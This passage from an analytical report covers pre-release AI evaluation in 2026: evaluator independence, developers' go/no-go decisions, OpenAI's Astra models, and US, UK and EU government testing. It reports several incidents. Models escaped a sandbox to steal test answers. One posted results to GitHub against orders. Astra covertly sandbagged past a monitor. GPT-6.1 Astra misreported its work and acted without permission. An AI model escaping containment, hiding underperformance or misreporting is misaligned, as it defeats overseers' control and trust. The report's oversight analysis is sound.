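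A delayed launch may be the largest cost, and it is the hardest to estimate. The developer bears it almost alone. It keeps selling its older models during the delay, so it loses only the extra income from the new one and any market share that competitors gain. If SecureBio's access to Astra had started on the same date but lasted 20 business days, the launch would have slipped by about three weeks. OpenAI could have avoided this delay by giving access three weeks earlier, if a suitable checkpoint existed then. The cost of a longer evaluation therefore depends heavily on when the developer starts planning for it.

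### How evaluators are funded and how independent they are

Taxpayers fund AISI and its American counterpart. METR said in one of its reports that, apart from free computing, it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. SecureBio receives money from the companies that cover its costs and from the European Commission. It belongs to a consortium, led by FAR.AI, that won a contract to monitor how AI could make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats more accessible. Over three years, SecureBio will supply existing biology tests to the Commission and develop new ones. Commercial firms can depend on developers more directly, because a developer may pay them for the evaluation or for something else.

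The main objection to these arrangements is that an evaluator may go easy on a company whose money it needs. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would carry out an embedded assessment, in which outsiders get employee-like access to the company. Accenture was already working with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, so a harsh finding could hurt sales that Accenture helps make. NPR reported that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict, and that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment. No evidence has emerged that the relationship affected any finding, but the work had only just begun.

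SecureBio answers the objection with a set of rules. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, gives developers no control over its research or analysis, and discloses in every public report whether it received money. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but have no authority to hide unfavourable results. These rules prevent a company from buying a particular conclusion. They offer less protection against losing future work, since a company that dislikes a report can hire another evaluator next time.

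METR avoids that pressure by refusing fees, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and the free computing it receives still give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. METR also shares an office building with some of their staff, and some of its people who worked on the evaluation in question have close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills it needs against possible bias. AISI is publicly funded and doesn't need OpenAI's money, but it also depends on access, because companies give it their unreleased models voluntarily.

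Access may therefore matter more than money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate their terms. He thinks this is why evaluators have to rush. An evaluator can refuse, as Apollo did with its formal assessment, but then it has less influence on the release and may fear losing access to the next model. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

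*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes several other remedies. Evaluators would have to disclose financial relationships, people moving between AI companies and auditing firms would face a waiting period, and terms of engagement would be standardised so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. The paper also calls for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine, such as a fund that all developers pay into and a separate body uses to hire evaluators. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that stand to gain from more auditing, so their case for expanding it should be examined carefully, although their rules on independence would restrict their own organisations too.

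Strict rules about past ties could also exclude the people who are best at the work. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British systems-assurance consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that experts in a small field will probably have had some contact with the people they assess. A ban on all past ties would leave very few candidates. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also do evaluations. They could add to the number of candidates, provided that developers give them access and somebody pays for the computing and security.

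Payment is also a poor guide to who controls the findings. Google DeepMind's paid evaluators choose their own methods, but according to the company's survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, they then hand over their analyses and raw data. The company's own experts rate how serious the outputs are and write the reports. OpenAI has the final say on what its system cards include, whether or not it paid the evaluator. A paid evaluator that publishes its own report can be more independent than an unpaid one whose findings appear only in the developer's summary.

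## Who decides whether a model goes on to the next stage

The developer decides what happens to a model next, though an outside evaluator may control what it publishes about the model. The developer makes four main go/no-go decisions: whether to continue a training run, whether to let its own staff use the model, whether to give selected customers access, and whether to open the model to everyone else. Each time, it can let the model proceed, hold it or stop it.

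### The bodies that decide

OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees these decisions. In November 2026 OpenAI used looser wording, writing that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear whether the group reviews every decision to advance a model.

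In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision on whether a model went on to the next stage to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy. Before deploying a model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named several internal councils, including its AGI Safety Council, that could approve the company's response when a model neared a dangerous level of capability. Both companies have since replaced these documents, so the arrangements may have changed.

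An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies it covered set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards fall short. The companies said only that they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards, so the policies left the decision to halt with the developer.

### Why METR wants decisions before launch

METR argues that a powerful AI model, unlike a car or a toy, can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Testing before release suits cars and toys because the people at risk are the ones who buy them. With AI, METR worries about theft, secret misuse by employees, and the model itself pursuing goals nobody intended. The model could, for example, sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers, even during training. A test done after internal use has begun can't prevent any of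 these.

METR argues that the decision to train a model is the hardest to reverse, although developers make it when they know least about the model. A developer can end the risks of customer misuse or internal use by stopping that use, but once the model exists, someone can steal it, even if nobody trains or uses it again. METR wants developers to forecast what a model will be able to do and to avoid building models that their safeguards could not handle. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It still considers testing before release necessary because it can prevent harm by outside users.

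Events in July 2026 supported this argument. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable unreleased model cheated on a cyber test by escaping OpenAI's isolated environment and breaking into a database that held the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aircraft crashing onto bystanders during a test flight.

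The harm happened during a capability test, before any customer had used these versions. A decision at launch would therefore have come too late, and testing earlier would not have been enough either. Evaluators need versions without guardrails for such tests, but these are also the most dangerous to run in a poorly isolated environment.

OpenAI has accepted much of METR's case. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It reports that earlier safeguards were very expensive and delayed its research, and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the monitored work. Its formal commitments are narrower. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers models it has deployed externally, but covers those it uses internally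 only "in some cases".

The table shows how OpenAI handled each decision in the second half of 2026.

| Decision | Who decides | Evidence | Is an outside finding required? | Can the outcome be "hold"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a training run | Safety, security and research staff can pause it; OpenAI did not name who approved the August restart | Monitoring alerts, smaller runs, security tests; more recently, safety cases | No stated requirement | Yes |
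| Start internal deployment | A safety review, which may involve the Safety Advisory Group | Alignment evaluations and a restricted period of use | No stated requirement | Yes, the evaluation is "blocking" |
| Open a limited release | Leadership, on the group's recommendation | Capability and safeguard assessments | Only if OpenAI thinks outside tests are warranted | Yes |
| Open a general release | Leadership, on the group's recommendation | The same assessments, plus any results from limited use | Only if OpenAI thinks outside tests are warranted | Yes |

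### Continuing a training run

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while the company used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence that the models behaved as intended.

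OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after publishing these conditions. It said that the new safety and security requirements were in place and that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It gave no results from the runs that were supposed to provide the evidence and did not mention any outside review, so outsiders could not judge whether OpenAI had met its own conditions for ending the hold.

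Staff can also halt a run that is already under way. In the system OpenAI described in August, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is unusual among the decisions described here.

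On 20 September, a research model in training found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That is much longer than 30 minutes, but the 30-minute rule applies only to the most serious class of alert, and Mint does not give this alert's class. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

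The company has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. The Control Room doesn't speed up the decision to stop, which may have accounted for most of the delay in September.

### Safety cases for training

Eight days after the September incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed the stricter condition that a developer have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, so an argument that a model is safe in an isolated training environment does not establish that it is safe on an employee's computer.

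The proposal has three parts: technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to training. It argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training as part of development.

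A hypothetical safety case for the run that went wrong on 20 September shows what the method could add. The main claim would be that continuing the run will not cause serious harm outside the company. Three claims might support it:

- The model cannot reach the internet.
- If it does, monitors will notice quickly.
- Staff can then stop it before it does damage.

For the first claim, OpenAI could cite its red-teaming, in which its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. The gap the model found would have refuted this claim. The argument would then have depended on the response time, with an alert after 15 minutes and a stop after two and a half hours. If OpenAI had written the case beforehand, reviewers could have asked whether that was fast enough for a model of this ability, and what would happen if the model hid its intentions from the monitors. The document probably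 would not have revealed the gap, but it would have shown how much depended on there being no gap.

The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the proposal would be enough, but thought that implementing it fully would be far better than current practice. In November OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced and acknowledged that its new requirements slow down releases. How well a safety case works as a check depends largely on who can reject it. If the staff who want to continue a run also judge the case for it, they may accept a weak argument. An outside reviewer would be a stronger check, but would need access to training details that companies guard closely.

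### Starting internal deployment

Internal deployment used to begin with little process, but OpenAI made it a formal decision for Astra. Its Preparedness Framework required safeguards for internal use because of the model's cyber abilities. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra had to pass alignment evaluations and then a period of restricted use before a wider group of employees could use it as a coding agent. In a policy statement that September, OpenAI called this a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate". The system card's account of internal deployment gives no pass mark and does not require anyone outside OpenAI to agree.

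OpenAI had recently seen what could happen without such a check. In July it disclosed that it had pulled back an unreleased model from internal use because of how the model behaved there. OpenAI had told the model to keep its benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, Transformer reports.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitors caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines on the company's network without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to log in to some that belonged to other employees. An outside reviewer might have rated this case as more severe. Replaying old failures is a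 sensible way to test a fix, but it provides little evidence about kinds of misbehaviour the model has not yet shown.

OpenAI did not restore every model. According to Fortune (2026), it has deactivated another unreleased model that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. This is the clearest example in 2026 of a developer stopping a model.

### How GPT-6 Astra reached its release

In early August, OpenAI's internal tests of Astra showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation. It also promised to recommend security controls to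 outside testers who ran the riskier evaluations.

The hold was therefore partial, and it was meant to change the conditions under which people worked on the model. Eleven days later, OpenAI had yet to move a significant number of Astra workloads to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first, which let it keep studying the model while much of the other work was paused.

By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it replaced "cannot rule out" with that finding. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the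 process. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected web browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were strong enough for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitors would have to stop the requests that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI had also built a "honeypot" test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it could not solve its task. The test used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

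Some of the evidence was less favourable. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which matters because OpenAI relies on monitors that read a model's reasoning as a second line of defence. In one experiment, testers told each model to deliberately answer questions about dangerous knowledge badly and hide this from a monitor. The monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes in the system card that it would probably be unable to reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

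Astra's ability to hide its behaviour matters for capability assessments as well as monitoring, because these assessments assume that the model is trying. The Critical finding for cyber is unaffected, since Astra had already shown that it could do the tasks. But OpenAI also decided that Astra had not reached the High threshold for speeding up AI research or the Critical threshold for biology, and deliberate underperformance could make either result too low. OpenAI responds that Astra hid its behaviour because testers had instructed it to, and that it broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in other tests. This is a reasonable argument for release, though part of it depends on behaviour tests that a model may recognise as tests.

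When OpenAI began the release on 3 September, it planned to extend advanced cyber access from the first testers to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For ordinary use, the limited and general releases were only days apart. The first organisations could have found a serious fault in that time, but OpenAI's announcement did not make wider access conditional on their findings.

### What outsiders contributed to the decision on Astra

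Several outside organisations tested Astra before its release. Irregular took part in the expert assessments of its cyber skills. SecureBio tested the model for four days and recorded the highest score it had seen on its virology test. A version of Astra without biology safeguards also produced the first answer to get full credit on a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, although SecureBio's experts questioned whether the method would work in practice. OpenAI kept the biology safeguards it already required at the High level and went ahead with the release.

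AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could let it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it would. When told to follow a particular rule in its written reasoning, Astra did so in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without writing down any reasoning for a monitor to read, Astra could solve, half the time, mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for its predecessor. AISI had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, the setting in which OpenAI most needed the monitors to work. OpenAI released the model without those results.

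AISI found that Astra carried out more unsanctioned supply-chain attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's honeypot test pointed the other way. Both results can be right because they involve different situations, and a model that has learned to avoid one kind of misconduct may still engage in another. Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's review of the launch, discusses AISI's finding alongside the system card, so OpenAI may well have known about the finding when it made its decision.

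According to the commentary *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the company had gone through the standard testing process with the government, which asked for no changes. The commentary's writer doubted that the people running those tests understood what was happening. It is also unclear from Brockman's account what OpenAI would have done if the government had asked for a delay.

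### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model. Internal tests had found that the model was not always honest about what it had or had not done, and that it continued with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

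Part of the difficulty was a trade-off between persistence and restraint. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. A model that keeps trying is more useful, but it may also continue when it should stop and ask. OpenAI decided that the model had gone too far toward persistence.

Astra reached the highest capability level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI released it after strengthening the safeguards. OpenAI stopped its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the model's behaviour, and reports of the decision do not mention a new capability threshold. The usual sequence, in which a dangerous capability leads to a test of safeguards, therefore does not explain this decision. OpenAI has not published any minimum score for honesty or for staying within a task's limits, so outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra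 fell short or whether an earlier model would have passed.

OpenAI has not disclosed whether any outside evaluator tested GPT-6.1 Astra, and its published explanation is based on its own tests. The decision covered only the release. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Zvi. The company has not said whether employees could still use the shelved version, which would matter more than the cancelled launch for the risks that METR describes.

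Zvi praised OpenAI for the decision and for announcing it openly. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. If he is right, the decision served both safety and OpenAI's commercial interest. Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI could skip one version without leaving customers with an outdated product. The case is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release even when a competitor is ahead, as Zvi judged Anthropic to be at the time. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that had dangerous faults but that customers liked.

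### What outside evaluators can do

Outside evaluators can report a problem to the developer, decline to give a verdict, or publish what they found if their contract allows it. None of these actions requires the developer to delay the model. For example, Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model anyway. In most outside testing, which is voluntary, an evaluator has a veto only if the developer grants one, and no developer is known to have done so.

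Evaluators can still influence a release. A developer that learns of a jailbreak will usually try to fix it, and one that knows a critical report is coming may prefer to deal with the problem first. But this influence is hard to measure. If OpenAI had delayed Astra by a week because of something SecureBio or AISI told it, the public might never have learned the reason. The public record shows a delay after the company's own evaluations and unspecified expert assessments, and a release before some outside work was finished.

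In November OpenAI gave outsiders a larger role. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements with four organisations, which will get access to such things as checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems:

- METR will carry out two assessments, on alignment and on monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
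- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

These agreements address part of METR's complaint, because outsiders can now study a model before anyone uses it. Such access could also have let outsiders check the evidence for restarting the large run in August, which nobody outside the company could do at the time. The arrangement ITPro describes gives the four organisations access and a chance to publish, but no power to stop a run. OpenAI favours a similar limit for the government's testing centre. Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes the company as wanting the centre to evaluate models and recommend safeguards but not to block releases.

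There are arguments against giving an evaluator a veto. It might have only a few days of access and a narrow area of expertise, and it could block a safe model because its own test harness was faulty. Evaluators would also face more commercial pressure if one of them could hold up a valuable product. A more modest power would be a right to delay, under which the developer would have to wait a fixed number of days after a serious finding and publish its reasons if it then went ahead. The developer would keep the final decision, but it could not ignore a serious finding just to meet a launch date.

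### When later results contradict a "go"

Developers often let a model proceed before all the tests are finished. This can be reasonable if the next stage is easy to reverse. For example, a company that gives a few trusted organisations access can withdraw it within hours, and may learn things from their use that laboratory tests would have missed. The decision is safer if the developer states in advance which result would reverse it, who will watch for that result, and when the remaining tests must be finished.

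Suppose a developer opens a limited release while an outside evaluator is still testing the safeguards. The developer could commit beforehand to delaying general release if more than 2% of dangerous requests get through. If the evaluator then finds that 5% do, general release should clearly be delayed. Without that commitment, the developer has to decide whether 5% is acceptable when customers are already waiting, and will find it easy to conclude that the problem can be fixed after launch.

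OpenAI's published commitments for Astra were less specific. It promised to keep testing, to share what it learned and to slow down when protections were insufficient. Futurum reports that OpenAI would not tolerate a further decline in monitorability without new ways to verify that its models remain aligned. That commitment sets a condition for Astra's successors but does not cover withdrawing Astra itself.

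After the launch, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the system card on 9 September to explain, among other things, how the honeypot test related to Astra's training. On 22 September it corrected health-related scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, and noted that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations. The change log for September records no new restriction on the model. On 29 September, the day after AISI published its findings on unsanctioned attacks, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. If a later test gave OpenAI reason to withdraw the model, it would now have to withdraw or rebuild those agents too.

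## Government testing before release

US government testers examined Astra before its release and, according to OpenAI's president, asked for no changes. Government testing adds a stage, usually after the company's own assessments and before the first customers get access. It can also change the timing of other stages, because the developer needs a testable model earlier and other evaluators may have to wait until the government has finished.

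### The American testing centre

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later signed agreements too. The agreements do not give the institute the power to approve releases. When the institute became CAISI in June 2025, the Commerce Department also gave it the task of assessing foreign systems for hidden vulnerabilities, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

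The centre has lost two directors this year. A new director lost the job within days in April, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent body, has also been its acting director since then. The centre's latest name, CAISSI, includes the term "Super Intelligence". In late September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The centre's budget remains far smaller than AISI's, which reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ* puts at about £66 million a year.

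CAISSI has also stopped publishing reports on how particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In 2024, readers could compare the American and British institutes' joint findings on o1 with OpenAI's own. CAISSI has published no such report on Astra, so the public has to rely largely on OpenAI's account of what the government concluded.

White House officials have taken a larger part in running the centre. Two former officials told AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics fear that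 the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders could hardly detect it while the centre publishes nothing.

### The 30 days in the June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' advanced cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for working with developers. A model above the test's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects sensitive government systems, decides which models qualify. The Commerce Department, which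 houses CAISI, has only a consulting role in this part of the order.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer can then choose together which partners take part in this limited release.

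The 30 days therefore end at limited release, not general release. Some accounts of the order are unclear about this. For example, the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) says the period ends when developers release models "more broadly", which many readers would take to mean general release.

The distinction matters most when a model stays in limited release. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. Counting back 30 days from that launch gives 2 August, but the model had no general release. Astra's limited and general releases were only days apart. Its 30 days would have started on 4 August, three days before OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out the Critical level. A developer that waits for its own results before approaching the government may therefore have to shorten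 the government's access or delay the limited release.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gives the government three days still fits the order's wording. The full 30 days before Astra's release would have included 22 weekdays, slightly more than the EU Code's benchmark of 20 business days. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for 30 days.

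The order does not specify which checkpoint the government should get, or whether officials must test again if the developer continues training. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model with dangerous biological knowledge but ordinary hacking skills would not qualify. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn everything the officials found. The order sets no pass mark for release and does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

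The threshold is classified, so developers cannot tell on their own whether their models qualify. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* says developers of models with strong cyber capabilities should expect to consult the government. It also notes that the order does not define "trusted partners".

The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models independently, with agencies keeping the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. But an extra assessor would have to share the 30 days with the agencies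 or start while the model is still in training.

### An unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework on schedule, around the beginning of August. In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that a White House official said the framework was complete and talks on next steps had begun. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it.

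Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the framework fills the gaps in the order, such as by setting a minimum period of access or requiring a new test after further training.

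The government could publish when its access to a model begins, which version it tests and who receives the results without revealing the test questions. The need to keep those questions secret is therefore a weak reason to withhold the procedure.

### Which government tests first

In late September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior US official and a person with knowledge of the matter, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the report. A British official then confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. The British government said AISI continued to work closely with the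 US government and both companies.

The US official said the White House wanted to protect American systems before partner countries received the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes the official as saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI nevertheless tested Astra before its release that month. That would be consistent with the policy if US agencies had finished with Astra first, but no public timetable shows whether they had.

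Before Politico's report, AISI had already lacked access to one model, Mythos 5.1, when it was released. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes a letter in which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access at that point. Anthropic announced at the time that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. The announcement suggests that the US government influenced who got the model, but it does not establish that Anthropic withheld it from AISI because of the request.

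When governments test in sequence, the second has less time. Suppose a developer has a suitable checkpoint 35 days before its limited release and US agencies take 30 days to test it. AISI gets five days if it must wait for them to finish, or up to 35 if both start at once. To give AISI 30 days while keeping the sequence, the developer would need the checkpoint 60 days before release or have to delay the launch.

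The White House withdrew the request in October. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, and the Straits Times carried a Reuters account of it (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI would keep its early access. He was confident that the institute could test the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

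No law required the companies to follow the original request, and the June order rules out using its framework to make approval mandatory. But refusing risked displeasing the White House, and the companies had reason to take the request seriously because the government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. They were therefore less free to refuse in practice than the word "voluntary" suggests.

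### Britain's voluntary access

No statute gives AISI a right to test models. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already gave the institute their recent core frontier models before deployment. He defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Less than two months later, AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1.

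A British testing law might not have changed that. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. A company that disliked the condition could also release its model elsewhere first. A law would be more useful against a developer that wanted to sell its model in Britain but refused to let AISI test it.

eWeek raises a further problem for anyone drafting such a law, which is whether it should cover only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, login details and network access. AISI's own results show why this matters. In 122 test runs in late July, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over ten runs, by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. A test of the model's written answers alone could not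 have produced these actions, but the results also say little about how often a customer's version, with its filters on, would behave in this way.

### What the EU requires before a model reaches the market

The EU's AI Act uses the phrase "placing on the market" instead of deployment or release. A developer does this when it first supplies a general-purpose model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges for the model. A limited release to a few European customers can therefore count, so the legal boundary may come before general release in Europe. A release confined to American organisations, like that of Mythos 5.1, would not count, even if hundreds of companies were using the model.

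The definition usually does not cover internal deployment. The Act's introductory text excludes models used purely for a company's internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could use a powerful model for its own research for months before placing it on the market. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly closes this gap. Developers that sign it commit to lighter evaluations at chosen points during development, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power, and to a full risk assessment before the model reaches the market.

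The full assessment covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. The developer decides whether each risk is acceptable and explains the decision in a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office. It normally delivers the report by the time it places the model on the market. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

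The Code requires outside evaluators for each of these risks unless the developer cannot find anyone qualified or the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier model that has completed the process. The second exception applies to each risk separately, so a developer could need outsiders to test a model's improved hacking skills while relying on its own staff for biology. That exemption would rest largely on the developer's judgement that the model's biological risk has not changed, which an outside biologist might have questioned.

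Developers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. After release, the Act allows the Commission to restrict a model or have the developer withdraw it from the market. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025, but companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's obligations in another way.

### Bills for a mandatory American review

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wants to make government review compulsory. He announced the American AI Security Act in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York. According to MeriTalk, the bill would oblige developers to let the NSA examine each covered model and to tell the agency how they trained it, how they tested its safety and how they plan to deploy it. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help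 someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would need a review before first releasing a model and again before deploying a substantially modified version.

The review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

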